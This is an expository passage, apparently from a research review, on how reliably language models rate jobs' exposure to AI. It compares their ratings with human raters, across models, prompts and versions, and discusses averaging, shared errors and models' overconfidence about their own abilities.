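With different prompts, the two GPT-4 runs agreed on whether a task is exposed at all 82.4 percent of the time. That is hardly more often than GPT-4 agreed with people (82.1 percent), so it would be unreasonable to expect much closer agreement with people. For E1, however, the two runs correlate at 0.61 and GPT-4 correlates with people at only 0.22, so sensitivity to wording doesn't explain why people and GPT-4 chose such different tasks.

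### How well people agree with each other

A kappa of 0.44 would be disappointing if human raters nearly always agreed with each other. Eloundou and colleagues compare GPT-4 with people and with itself, but they don't compare people with each other. In studies that do, people disagree a good deal.

For *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts from universities and companies rated how far current AI could automate various work tasks, with at least two experts per task. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.539 on these ratings and 0.511 on how much human involvement the tasks would need. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, works for any number of raters, and is unrelated to the alpha exposure score. Both values are only moderate, even though the researchers arranged additional reviews to keep each task's ratings close together.

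In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) had eight language models estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, what share of each task in UK Civil Service job adverts current AI could perform. Fifteen specialists who develop and evaluate AI tools for the Civil Service then scored 71 of these tasks with the same rubric. The specialists agreed poorly with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.361), but the models' average scores correlated at 0.894 with the specialists' average scores.

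Both results can be true because averaging removes much of each rater's individual variation. A typical specialist's scores correlated at 0.664 with the specialists' average. The individual models' correlations with that average ranged from 0.676 to 0.874, so even the weakest model was about as close to it as a typical specialist.

Comparing an average of eight models with individual people would favor the models, so Ledingham and colleagues also compared panels with panels. They randomly split the specialists into groups of eight and seven, 500 times over, and checked how well the group of eight and the eight models each matched the group of seven. The average correlation was 0.89 for the specialists and 0.87 for the models. This is a strong argument for using several models instead of hiring a panel of AI experts, at least to rank tasks.

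The levels of the scores matched less well. The models' average was about 0.04 lower than the specialists', and the gap widened for high-scoring tasks. The gap hardly affects a ranking, but it could change the number of jobs above a cut-off. The test was small, with tasks from only ten roles in one country's civil service.

*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work* (2026) found a similar pattern with questions about what makes work meaningful and how AI should fit into it. On a five-point scale, a language model's ratings differed from experts' by an average of 1.10 points, and the experts' ratings differed from each other's by about 1.02. The model agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with one another, but neither agreement was very close, since two raters choosing points at random would differ by an average of 1.6.

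### Raters who know the work

The experts in most of these comparisons knew more about AI than about the jobs. People who do the jobs can know too little about AI. For example, a payroll clerk may never have tried using a language model on a payroll run.

The ILO's 2025 index is an attempt to combine workers' and experts' knowledge. According to NASK, the Polish research institute that built the index with the ILO, workers from all major occupational groups assessed in a large survey how far AI could automate a representative sample of tasks from the Polish job classification. The researchers compared these answers with a survey of experts, then held several rounds of Delphi-style discussion, in which experts revise their judgements after hearing what the others think.

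Basing the scores on a survey of workers gives workers more influence than in *GPTs are GPTs*, but it makes agreement between people and the model harder to interpret. Because the model extends the survey answers to further tasks, its scores should resemble the workers' ratings. A fair test would withhold some of those ratings from the model and see how well it predicts them. Even a perfect result would only mean that the model can predict workers' opinions. If Polish workers in 2025 underrated AI because few had used it for their own tasks, a model that predicted their ratings well would also underrate AI on thousands of other tasks.

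*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) avoids this problem by showing people what AI produces, so they don't have to imagine what a language model could do. The researchers wrote 12,078 concrete examples of 6,648 O\*NET tasks and had five language models from a pool of 41 attempt each example. People with relevant job experience checked that the examples were realistic and then scored the results.

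The evaluators saw only tasks that GPT-4 had already screened, keeping those with a predicted time saving of at least 10 percent. They could therefore identify tasks where GPT-4 had overestimated the saving, but not tasks it had wrongly excluded.

### When agreement means accuracy

Agreement between a model and human raters proves more for some kinds of ratings than for others. In *Assessing Occupations Through Artificial Intelligence*, Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands (2024) asked 2,429 British people to rate either the prestige or the social value of occupations from 0 to 100. They then had GPT-4 rate 580 occupational titles in the same way, 50 times each, instructing it to answer as an average UK resident. Correlations between GPT-4's scores and the respondents' were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, although GPT-4's scores were consistently too high.

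GPT-4's ratings were closest to those of white respondents over 25, and furthest from those of non-white men of all ages and non-white women over 55. *A technological construction of society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2025), the journal version of the study, reports that GPT-4 substantially over- or underestimated many occupations, especially new digital jobs and stigmatised or illegal ones. A model can correlate highly with human raters overall and still make large errors on the occupations a user cares about.

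Matching people's opinions makes a language model right about an occupation's prestige, which consists of what people think of it, but not necessarily about its exposure. Whether a language model would halve the time it takes to write an inspection report is a fact about the model and the report, and people can be wrong about it. When a model's exposure labels match people's, we learn that it applies the rubric much as they do, rather than responding only to superficial features of the wording, such as whether a task mentions a computer. But Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) warn in *Global Automation Atlas* that agreement across models and prompts can reflect shared errors, and the same is true of agreement between models and people.

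A British comparison can exclude one kind of shared error. Henseke and colleagues had nine language models rate 44 general work activities in 25 groups of occupations, and weighted the ratings by how important British workers said each activity was in their jobs. They then compared the resulting index with both versions of the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. It correlated at 0.758 with the version that people rated and at 0.753 with the version that GPT-4 rated. (Such correlations are not automatic: with Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities, the correlation was −0.58.)

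If language models read task descriptions in a way that people don't, an index made by language models should resemble GPT-4's scores more than the human ones. It doesn't, which is good but not conclusive evidence against the idea that these models agree with each other mainly because they are all language models. These two older sets of scores are similar at the occupation level, partly because the researchers tuned GPT-4's prompt towards their own labels, so a third index would probably correlate about equally with both anyway. Two differences could also cancel out. For example, GPT-4's scores might share a bias with the newer models but also contain more random error than the human scores.

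The comparison cannot detect an error that people and models share, for instance because both reflect the same public beliefs about AI. Such an error would raise both correlations. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether such a bias exists or how large it is.

People and GPT-4 disagreed about whether to choose E1 for 19 percent of tasks. If each task has a correct answer, at least one of them must have been wrong on at least half of these, or nearly 10 percent of all tasks. That is a high error rate for a label that each of them gave to only about 15 percent of tasks.

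## What happens when other models, prompts or versions do the rating

Most published exposure scores come from one language model that rated each task once. In 2026, several teams tested whether other models would give similar ratings. One team calls such scores "highly fragile", while another calls its own index "highly robust" to the choice of model. Much of this apparent conflict disappears when we look at the jobs' ranking separately from how high their scores are. Most of the rest comes from differences in the rubrics and in the jobs that the models rated.

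### The 2023 rubric with newer models

Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) were more pessimistic in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*. They gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the rubric from *GPTs are GPTs* and had each model label the same O\*NET tasks. According to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's summary, the models agreed on 57 to 73 percent of the labels, and mean exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51.

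The agreement looks worse after correcting for chance. Ledingham and colleagues cite a Cohen's kappa of 0.36 between Gemini and Claude in the same study. GPT-4 and the human raters of 2023 reached about 0.44, so the two newer models seem to have agreed with each other less than GPT-4 did with people.

Some of this probably comes from reusing a prompt that its makers had tuned to GPT-4, since the prompt can't be retuned for GPT-5 or Claude in a word-for-word replication. The rubric also describes the limits of an early-2023 language model. If one rater follows that description and another goes by what chatbots can do now, the first will label summarising a long report E2 and the second will label it E1, even if they agree about the work.

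Accounts of the study for a general audience sometimes confuse its figures. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* gives 14 to 51 percent as the share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect. Yin's own opinion piece for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives the same range as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The paper's abstract reports a 3.6-fold difference in mean exposure, and 0.51 is about 3.6 times 0.14, so the figures are means, not shares of occupations.

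The share of occupations in the "high risk" group is a separate result, and it varies much more. According to Northwestern University, the share is 3 percent with one model and 51 percent with another. The number 51 appears in both results, which may be why they were confused. "Risk" is also too strong a word, since the rubric's labels only concern time saved.

Yin told Northwestern University that the models also disagree about which jobs are more exposed than others, and that their rankings "barely correlate". For example, Claude 4.5 ranks accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranks them much lower. The models disagree similarly about advertising managers and chief executives. This is the most damaging finding, because a student comparing two careers needs only the ranking, but it is also the one that other teams have not reproduced.

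### Nine models and one set of British jobs

Henseke and colleagues ran the broadest test of this kind on a single index. Their nine raters were three versions of Google's Gemini Pro (1.5, 2.5 and 3.1), five OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Luna, and GLM 5.2. Each model had 1,100 "cells" to rate, each combining one of 44 work activities with one of 25 groups of occupations. Two of the models did this five times and the other seven once, for 18,698 ratings in all.

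The rubric keeps the 2023 version's labels, E0 to E3, and its half weight for added software, but it counts a task as exposed if a language model would save 25 percent of the time rather than 50. The rating model also divides 100 percent of probability among the four labels instead of choosing one. This suits broad activities such as problem solving, which AI can speed up only in part. If a model gives an activity 30 percent for E0, 40 percent for E1 and 30 percent for E2, the activity scores 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. With a single label, it would have been rated E1 and scored 1.

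The nine models ranked the 44 activities similarly, with correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.74 to 0.92 and a median of 0.81. All nine put physical strength and physical stamina in the last two places. Writing long documents, reading them, keeping up to date and applying new knowledge had the highest average positions, and no model ranked any of the four below 19th. Every model placed workers in the two more skilled groups of occupations at least 31 percentile points above those in the two less skilled groups.

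The ranks of individual occupations varied more between models. Research and development managers came first of 78 occupations on average, but 11th with one model. Media professionals came third on average, but ranged from 1st to 15th. These ranks varied so much partly because the survey included only 18 research and development managers and 34 media professionals. The bottom of the list was steadier, and no model ranked elementary construction occupations higher than 72nd. Such a ranking can therefore be trusted to separate office work from manual work, but not to show whether an occupation comes second or tenth.

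The levels, however, varied widely when only the model changed. Mean exposure ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, and the share of British jobs that scored above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent. Depending on the model, a reader could conclude that AI will greatly affect almost no British jobs or more than a third of them.

### How one ranking gives two different shares

Results can range from almost none to 38 percent even when the rankings correlate at 0.74 or more. Invented scores for five jobs show how this can happen. Rater B ranks the jobs exactly as rater A does but scores each one 0.10 higher.

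| Job | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Nurse | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Sales manager | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Accountant | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Proofreader | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Mean | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Share of jobs above 0.5 | 0% | 60% |

The two raters' scores have a correlation of 1, and their means differ by less than the highest and lowest of the nine models' means do. Yet with a cut-off of 0.5, three of the five jobs count as highly exposed under B's scores and none do under A's, because those three jobs have scores so close to 0.5 that a small shift moves them all across it. With a cut-off of 0.4, the same three jobs would have counted as highly exposed under both.

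The share of workers in occupations that score above a cut-off is therefore unusually sensitive to changes in the ratings. It is also the statistic that newspapers and ministries most like to quote, because it turns an abstract score into a number of workers.

Changing the definition of exposure can shift the estimated level of exposure as much as changing the rater. Henseke and colleagues raised the time saving a task needs to count as exposed from 25 to 50 percent and left the rest of the prompt alone. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5, the cutoff for high exposure, fell from 29 percent to 4 percent. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation between the old and new versions of 0.90 across cells and 0.91 across workers.

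For this reason they convert the scores to percentiles before using them, so that each worker's score is a position in the ranking. But percentiles don't measure how many jobs are exposed, because a tenth of workers will always be in the top tenth, even if AI could do almost nothing.

### What changes the ranking

Rankings are steadier than levels, but they aren't fixed. Henseke and colleagues varied one feature of the rating process at a time to see what changes the rankings. They measured reliability with an intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between cells with the differences that arise when someone repeats the rating. It equals 1 if two sets of ratings differ at most by a constant, so a shift like the one between raters A and B above doesn't lower it.

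| What varies | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of the average | Ratings in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 0.962 | 0.992 | 5 |
| Seed (GPT-4o) | 0.891 | 0.976 | 5 |
| Wording of the prompt (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.845 | 0.956 | 4 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.841 | 0.963 | 5 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.745 | 0.897 | 3 |
| Company | 0.756 | 0.903 | 3 |

The column for one rating is the one to compare across rows, since the averages combine different numbers of ratings.

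Language models choose their words partly at random, and the seed determines the outcome of those random choices. Changing only the seed had the least effect on the ratings. Turning the randomness off also made little difference. GPT-4o's ratings without it correlated at 0.91 with its ordinary ratings, which correlated at 0.90 with each other. A researcher who gets nearly the same scores from five runs of one model therefore knows that the model is consistent, but still knows very little about what another model would have answered.

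Even this consistency depends on the task. Henseke and colleagues mention that Skills England, a UK government body, got significantly different scores from repeated runs of the same prompts when it used language models to build a national classification of skills, and had to revise its scoring procedure.

The prompt variants were mild. One simplified the wording, one had fewer worked examples, and one left out the reference to technology that workplaces already use. Reliability still fell to 0.845. This result is for a single model, so others may be more or less sensitive to prompt changes.

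Perhaps most surprisingly, the version rows show that switching between versions of Gemini changed the ranking about as much as switching to a different company's model. A team that tests its scores on the latest model from each of three companies could therefore still underestimate how much the scores depend on the model. And if a team updates an index every year with the newest version of the same model, some of the changes in the index will come from the new version.

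Ledingham and colleagues found something similar when they rescored about 93,000 tasks from UK Civil Service job adverts with older versions of two of their eight models. On a 0 to 1 scale, the older versions gave scores about 0.1 lower on average. They also ranked the roles differently. The correlation between old and new versions was 0.54 for Meta's Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova, compared with 0.68 between two current models from different companies.

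The older model's lower scores could be roughly right for the AI of its time, because the prompt was about what current AI systems could do and an older model was presumably trained on text about older systems. But this explains the lower level better than the changes in ranking, unless the newer systems improved much more at some kinds of office work than at others. The comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from changes in the technology and how much from using a different model as the rater.

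### Which parts of a prompt matter

Before the main study, Ledingham and colleagues tested their prompt piece by piece. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score 5,623 tasks with an initial prompt, reran the same prompt to see how much the scores vary without any changes, and then tried eleven variants. Most changes made almost no difference. For example, 92 to 95 percent of scores stayed within 0.1 of the original when the prompt left out the verbal descriptions of the score bands or told the model to adopt a persona, compared with 95 percent in the rerun.

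Three changes to the prompt had large effects. Removing the scale's numeric bands shifted the distribution of scores 27 times as far as the rerun did and lowered scores by 13 percent on average. Removing the instruction to reason before scoring shifted the distribution 12 times as far as the rerun, and removing the rubric shifted it 9.5 times as far.

These results suggest that a score of 0.6 on an exposure scale has no fixed meaning for a language model and that much of its meaning comes from the prompt. If so, two models given the same detailed bands should produce more similar score levels than two models left to interpret the scale themselves. The test used only one model, though, so it shows how far the scores move but not whether the same bands would bring different models' scores closer together.

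### Studies that find close agreement

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink call their index, which measures how suitable each task is for reinforcement learning, "highly robust". They knew of the results from Yin and colleagues and repeated their own rating with two more models. The occupation scores from Gemini 3.8 Flash, their main rater, correlated at 0.971 with those from GPT-5.6 Luna and at 0.965 with those from GLM-5.3. For single tasks, correlations between the models ranged from 0.868 to 0.898. All three models gave computing and mathematical occupations the highest average score and construction the lowest.

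The average score across occupations was also similar between models, at 29.0 with Gemini, 29.3 with GPT and 33.1 with GLM on a scale from 0 to 100.

Dominski and colleagues, who rate tasks at four stages of AI, report almost equally close agreement. They chose Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as raters after trying seven models on 1,000 tasks. Correlations between pairs of models were 0.87 to 0.91 for tasks and above 0.9 for occupations. When they ran one model again on 1,000 tasks, its new scores had correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with its earlier ones.

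The models' score levels differed considerably, but the researchers argue that this matters little, because a model that scores higher does so for nearly every occupation and leaves the gaps between occupations much the same. In their results, however, GPT gave the highest average of the three for machine learning before chatbots and the lowest for AI agents, while Claude did the reverse, so neither model scores consistently higher than the other. Their scores imply different amounts of improvement in AI between the two stages, and the researchers go on to use that improvement. The study needs the models to agree on which occupations' scores rose most, and agreement on the scores at any one stage doesn't guarantee this.

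In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), a study of Chinese job adverts, fourteen models scored work on several dimensions. The study measured reliability with a stricter version of the intraclass correlation, which also falls when some models score consistently higher than others. The reliability of a single model was 0.81 for exposure to language models. Across all the dimensions, it ranged from 0.57 for how far AI would complement the worker to 0.92 for manual skill.

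Ledingham and colleagues found somewhat lower agreement among eight models. The models' rankings of tasks correlated at 0.71 to 0.87, with an average of 0.76. A single model's reliability was 0.687 on the intraclass correlation, a stricter measure that also counts differences in the level of the scores. They conclude that the models agree substantially on the order of tasks but only moderately on the scores themselves.

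### Why the studies reach different verdicts

The results differ partly because the studies measure agreement differently. Yin and colleagues count how often two models chose the same label, while the teams that report close agreement mostly use correlations, which ignore any constant difference between raters' scores. The scores from raters A and B above correlate perfectly, although the two never give a job the same score.

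Even two kappas may not be comparable. Ledingham and colleagues report an average of 0.693 between pairs of models, nearly double the 0.36 for Gemini and Claude, but theirs is a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. A difference of 0.1 therefore counts a ninth as much as a difference of 0.3, whereas ordinary kappa treats every difference as complete disagreement.

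Sorting tasks into categories can also exaggerate small differences between models. Suppose one model estimates that a chatbot would cut the time for a task by 45 percent and another estimates 55 percent. On a graded scale, they nearly agree. Under the 2023 rubric, the first model must label the task E0 or E2 and the second will label it E1, so the task can score 0 with one and 1 with the other. If many tasks lie close to the 50 percent line and one model's estimates are consistently a little higher, many labels change in the same direction and the averages move far apart.

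Henseke and colleagues provide some evidence that the rubric is responsible. They had one of their models rate the British activities using the original 2023 rubric, with its single labels. These ratings correlated at only 0.57 with the same model's ratings under the new rubric, which is lower than the correlation between any two of the nine models. So changing the rubric changed the ranking more than changing the model did. The original rubric's stricter time threshold can't explain much of this, because raising the threshold alone had left a correlation of 0.90. A stricter threshold should also lower the scores, but the original rubric gave a mean of 0.54, higher than any of the nine models gave under the new one. The single labels are a likely cause, although the two rubrics also differ in other ways.

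This may also help to explain why Yin found that the rankings barely correlate. Her article for IZA World of Labor refers to "direct exposure", the usual name for E1. If the rankings count only E1 tasks, we would expect them to agree poorly, since people and GPT-4 largely disagreed about E1 in 2023 and agreed much better once E2 tasks were counted as well. Rankings based on both labels might have agreed more.

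The variety of jobs on the list also affects the correlation between raters. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate the entire US economy, and their average scores range from 7.6 for construction to 56.1 for computing and mathematical occupations. Any sensible rater will put programmers above stonemasons, and such easy comparisons raise the correlation. The paper's rubric raises it further because it gives a score of 0 to the many tasks that require a body, and any two of the models agree on whether a body is required for about 94 to 95 percent of tasks.

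The same researchers show that a high correlation across the economy can come largely from agreement about which jobs are physical. Across all tasks, their occupation scores correlate at 0.912 with the 2023 beta scores based on GPT-4's labels. When they leave out tasks that require a body, the correlation drops to 0.379. The correlation with beta scores based on human labels drops from 0.854 to −0.102. The two indices measure different things, so these drops don't show that the three raters disagree about office work.

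The Civil Service study is a harder test because its jobs are much more alike. Average exposure ranges only from 0.30 to 0.37 across grades and from 0.31 to 0.48 across professions. Small differences between raters are enough to reorder roles this close together, which is probably why two current models' ratings of roles correlated at only 0.68. A student can rely on almost any of these indices to compare accountancy with roofing, but they are less reliable for the more common choice between similar occupations, such as accountancy and human resources.

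| Study | Form of the answer | Agreement on ranking | Difference in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | One of four labels | "Barely correlate" | Mean 0.14 to 0.51 |
| Henseke and colleagues | Probabilities for four labels | 0.74 to 0.92 across cells | Mean 0.29 to 0.46 |
| Ledingham and colleagues | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | 0.71 to 0.87 for tasks | Older versions about 0.1 lower |
| Dominski and colleagues | Average of three percentages | 0.87 to 0.91 for tasks | Considerable, and varies by stage |
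| Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink | Physical check, then eight scores | About 0.97 for occupations | Mean 29.0 to 33.1 out of 100 |

The two studies with the closest agreement both cover the entire US economy and break the question into smaller parts, so the agreement is not due to the models alone. Closer agreement also doesn't make a rubric better. Models would agree almost perfectly on a rubric that asked only whether a task involves heavy lifting, but the scores would be of little use for estimating exposure to AI.

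### What averaging over models gains

Since no single model has a special claim to be right, several teams average over a panel. Henseke and colleagues describe what this can achieve by splitting the rating that rater $r$ gives to cell $c$ into four parts:

$$G_c(r) = G_c^* + b_c + \delta_c(r) + u_c(r)$$

Here $G_c^*$ is the true exposure, $b_c$ is an error that all the raters share, $\delta_c(r)$ is a deviation typical of a company's models or of one version, and $u_c(r)$ is the deviation specific to rater $r$ and cell $c$. Averaging shrinks $u$, because one model's odd rating of a cell tends to cancel another's. It also shrinks $\delta$ if the panel includes models from different companies and different versions.

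In their data, about a quarter of the variation in ratings came from the raters and the rest from differences between cells. Of that quarter, 11 percent reflected the company, 17 percent reflected the version, and 72 percent was specific to a single pairing of rater and cell. Averaging works well here because most of the disagreement has no pattern and tends to cancel out. The reliability of the ranking rose from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for the average of nine.

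A standard formula shows how quickly the gains arrive. If one rating has reliability $R$, the average of $k$ ratings has reliability

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1 + (k-1)R}$$

If a single model's ratings have a reliability of $R = 0.75$, averaging the ratings of three models raises it to 0.90, nine to 0.96, and twenty would raise it to 0.98. Most of the benefit comes from the first few models, so even a team with a small budget has little reason to rely on one. In *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title*, a single model's reliability was only 0.57 on the hardest dimension, but the fourteen models together reached 0.95 to 0.99.

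The 0.96 refers to the ranking, and averaging does much less to make the estimated level of exposure reliable. Averaging nine models gives a single figure for the share of highly exposed jobs, but that figure depends on which models the researchers included. If Ledingham and colleagues had kept the older versions of two of their eight models, the average score would have been about 0.025 lower. That is a small change in the mean, but it could move many jobs across a cut-off if their scores are close to it. In her article for IZA World of Labor, Yin recommends publishing the range as well as the average, which at least lets readers see how much the estimates vary between models.

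Averaging can also hide different interpretations of the question. The tasks that most divided the eight models in the Civil Service ratings were mainly administrative and clerical, and 82 percent came from roles in a single junior grade. About half the models scored these tasks near zero, and the other half scored them high. Their written explanations showed that they had interpreted the rubric differently, usually on whether the task needed a person to be involved or physically present. If four models give such a task 0.1 and four give it 0.8, the average is 0.45, which is wrong on either interpretation. Adding more models would not fix this, but a clearer rubric would help.

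Ledingham and colleagues kept Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the average of the Civil Service ratings, although it disagreed most with the other models. Without it, agreement among the remaining raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, would have risen from 0.673 to 0.719. Keeping it seems right, because a model that differs from the others isn't necessarily less accurate.

Averaging does not reduce the shared error $b_c$. If all nine models overrated how much AI helps with writing reports, their average rating would also be too high, and the reliability would still be 0.96.

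## Circularity and whether models can judge their own abilities

Language models might well share an error about exposure, because they are rating technology like themselves. In a passage that Northwestern University quotes, Yin and colleagues write that "the approach is circular," since the technology under study is also the instrument that measures it. This objection combines several concerns, and evidence that settles one may not bear on the others.

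| Concern | How it could distort the scores | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-favouring | A model overrates technology like itself, or its maker's products | Comparing models' predictions of their own success with the results; changing only the product named in the prompt |
| Training text | A model repeats published exposure studies and reports of AI use instead of assessing the task | Ratings from models trained before those texts existed; testing whether newer models' ratings move towards tasks people already use AI for |
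| Compromised checks | The data used to test the scores reflect the same beliefs, or a language model sorted them | Checks that involve neither language models nor people's opinions about AI |
| Commercial interest | A firm that sells AI chooses the question, the prompt or the raters | Replication by researchers with no stake in the result |

### Why averaging cannot reveal a shared error

The error model from Henseke and colleagues shows why more raters can't settle these concerns. In it, model $r$'s rating of cell $c$ is the true exposure $G_c^*$ plus the shared error $b_c$ and two deviations, $\delta_c(r)$ and $u_c(r)$, that vary between models. The average over $R$ models is

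$$\bar G_c = G_c^* + b_c + \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left[\delta_c(r) + u_c(r)\right]$$

If the deviations in the sum are independent and average zero, they tend to cancel, and the variance of their average is $1/R$ of the variance for a single model. With nine models, the typical size of the average deviation is a third of that for a single model. The shared error $b_c$ doesn't shrink, because it is the same for every model and averaging leaves it unchanged.

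Comparing the models with each other doesn't reveal it either. The difference between two models' ratings of the same cell is

$$G_c(r) - G_c(s) = \left[\delta_c(r) - \delta_c(s)\right] + \left[u_c(r) - u_c(s)\right]$$

and $b_c$ has dropped out. If anything, a shared error that varies between cells can make a panel look more reliable, since all the models then make the same distinctions between cells, whether or not those distinctions are real.

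Suppose the true exposure is 0.40 for writing reports and 0.50 for checking invoices, but every model overrates report writing by 0.20 because much of what people publish about AI is about writing. Averaging more models would only bring the estimates closer to 0.60 and 0.50, which is the wrong order. If the models overrated both activities by the same amount, the order would be right and only the levels would be wrong. Using ranks instead of levels therefore protects against a shared error that is the same for every activity, but not against one that favours certain kinds of work.

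### Whether rating exposure is self-assessment

Yin and colleagues write in their abstract that researchers use language models to "self-assess occupational exposure". That suggests a model reporting on its own abilities, but GPT-4 wasn't quite doing that in 2023, because the prompt described a model with fixed limits. Eloundou and colleagues note that the models available through ChatGPT when they collected the labels came from the GPT-3.5 family, so an early GPT-4 was nominally rating tools weaker than itself. They add that what they had seen of GPT-4 strongly motivated their rubric, so they probably had in mind a model somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

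The phrase fits later studies even less well. When Yin and colleagues reused the rubric, Claude and Gemini were rating a competitor's model, and GPT-5 was rating a predecessor. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) had seven fairly small models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters each, rate what a much larger "frontier agentic chatbot" could do. Mouchel and colleagues suspect this made the ratings too low.

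A model that tried to describe its own abilities would have little information about them. Its training text ends before its release, so nearly everything in that text about AI at work describes earlier systems. If a researcher asks about "current" AI a year after the release, the model's answer may be two generations out of date. It is therefore as plausible that a model would understate its abilities as overstate them. The evidence from GPT-4's labels is mixed. Its average beta was slightly above the human raters', but it tended to rate the most exposed occupations lower than they did.

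"Self-assessment" is still a reasonable description in a weaker sense, because a language model is rating what language models can do. If models misjudge the abilities of language models in general, changing which one the prompt names makes little difference. The best evidence on whether they do comes from experiments in which models predict their own success and researchers then check the results.

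### Predicting success before trying

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues studied how models evaluate their own answers. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) places their work among many methods for eliciting confidence from a model. In much of this research, the model states its confidence after answering. An exposure rater has to judge a task from its description, before anyone has attempted it, so predictions made in advance are the better comparison.

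*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python tasks. Each model estimated its probability of solving each task and, separately, tried to solve it. All the models overestimated how often they would succeed, but most models' estimates distinguished the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance. The paper measured this as the probability that a model gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen task it solved than to one it failed, where 0.5 is chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at making this distinction, although the Claude models showed signs of improvement.

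The models' predictions were too high on average, but the models were more likely to be able to do tasks with higher predictions. Exposure scores show a similar pattern, where the ranking of jobs is more trustworthy than the level of exposure.

The same researchers tested whether experience corrects the overconfidence. They offered each model nine work contracts in a row. Each contract paid a dollar if the model solved a coding task and cost it a dollar if it failed, and the tasks were chosen so that the model could do about half of them. The model saw the outcome of every contract it accepted. After eight contracts, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half the offers, and its profits rose, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. In a third experiment, with 500 longer programming tasks, the Claude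 Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Knowing more about a task evidently doesn't guarantee a better estimate, so longer task descriptions might not do much to correct exposure ratings.

Coding tasks with automatic tests are a narrow sample of work. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), eleven models took a variety of reasoning tests. They were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but underconfident on the easiest ones. If exposure ratings follow this pattern, they will be too high for work that AI does badly and too low for work it does well. For example, two tasks with true success rates of 20 and 95 percent might get predictions of 55 and 85 percent. These predictions rank the tasks correctly but shrink the gap between them from 75 points to 30, and shifting both by the same amount would not correct them.

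*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) comes closest to testing how well a model can rate exposure. Models rated their own skill from a description of a prediction task, and these ratings were comparatively unreliable predictors of their performance. Performance also varied widely between tasks based on the same dataset, so a model's general command of a subject didn't explain its results. This is a problem for exposure ratings too, because a model given a task description such as "prepare financial statements" can do little more than reason from how good AI is at accounting in general.

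### When weaker models rate stronger ones

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models on tasks that an AI agent carries out by typing commands into a computer, such as configuring a server or repairing software. One model, GLM-5.2, is also one of the British index's nine raters. The other two, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, are small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model read the task description and estimated its own chance of success. The table shows each model's success rate in a single attempt and its approximate prediction, calculated by adding the reported overconfidence to the success rate.

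| Model | Success, easier benchmark | Prediction | Success, harder benchmark | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 62% | 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 32% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 22% | 63% |

The models' predictions differ much less than their results. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88 percent chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. The researchers chose this single example as an illustration, but it fits the table. The models seem to estimate how feasible a task sounds for an AI system, more than how likely they are to solve it themselves.

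A model's overconfidence about itself matters less for exposure ratings, because the rubric asks about a described system. Qwen3.5-9B's prediction for itself on the harder benchmark (63 percent) happens to be close to what GLM-5.2 achieved (62 percent), so a small model that is badly overconfident about itself could be about right about a stronger one. Small raters would understate exposure, as Mouchel and colleagues suspect, only if their limited knowledge of stronger systems outweighed this optimism. Their study can't determine whether it does, because it has no measured time savings to compare with the ratings.

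Predicting whether an agent will succeed is also different from predicting whether AI will save a worker time. An agent may fail to finish a piece of software but write enough of it that a programmer could complete it in half the usual time. It may also succeed at a task that would have taken the worker only a few minutes. None of these experiments had a person do the work with and without AI, so a rater's overconfidence in them, such as GLM-5.2's 13 to 15 points, can't simply be subtracted from its exposure scores.

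### Whether models favour AI

Overconfidence could be a general failing unrelated to any bias towards AI. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, isolated models' bias towards their own answers by presenting identical answers sometimes as the model's own and sometimes as the user's. Across six models, confidence was up to 26 percent higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, and presenting it as the user's reduced overconfidence.

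This "ownership bias" probably doesn't directly affect exposure ratings, because the model is rating a task description rather than its own answer. The risk is greater when researchers ask a model to review its earlier ratings or to choose between its own label and a person's.

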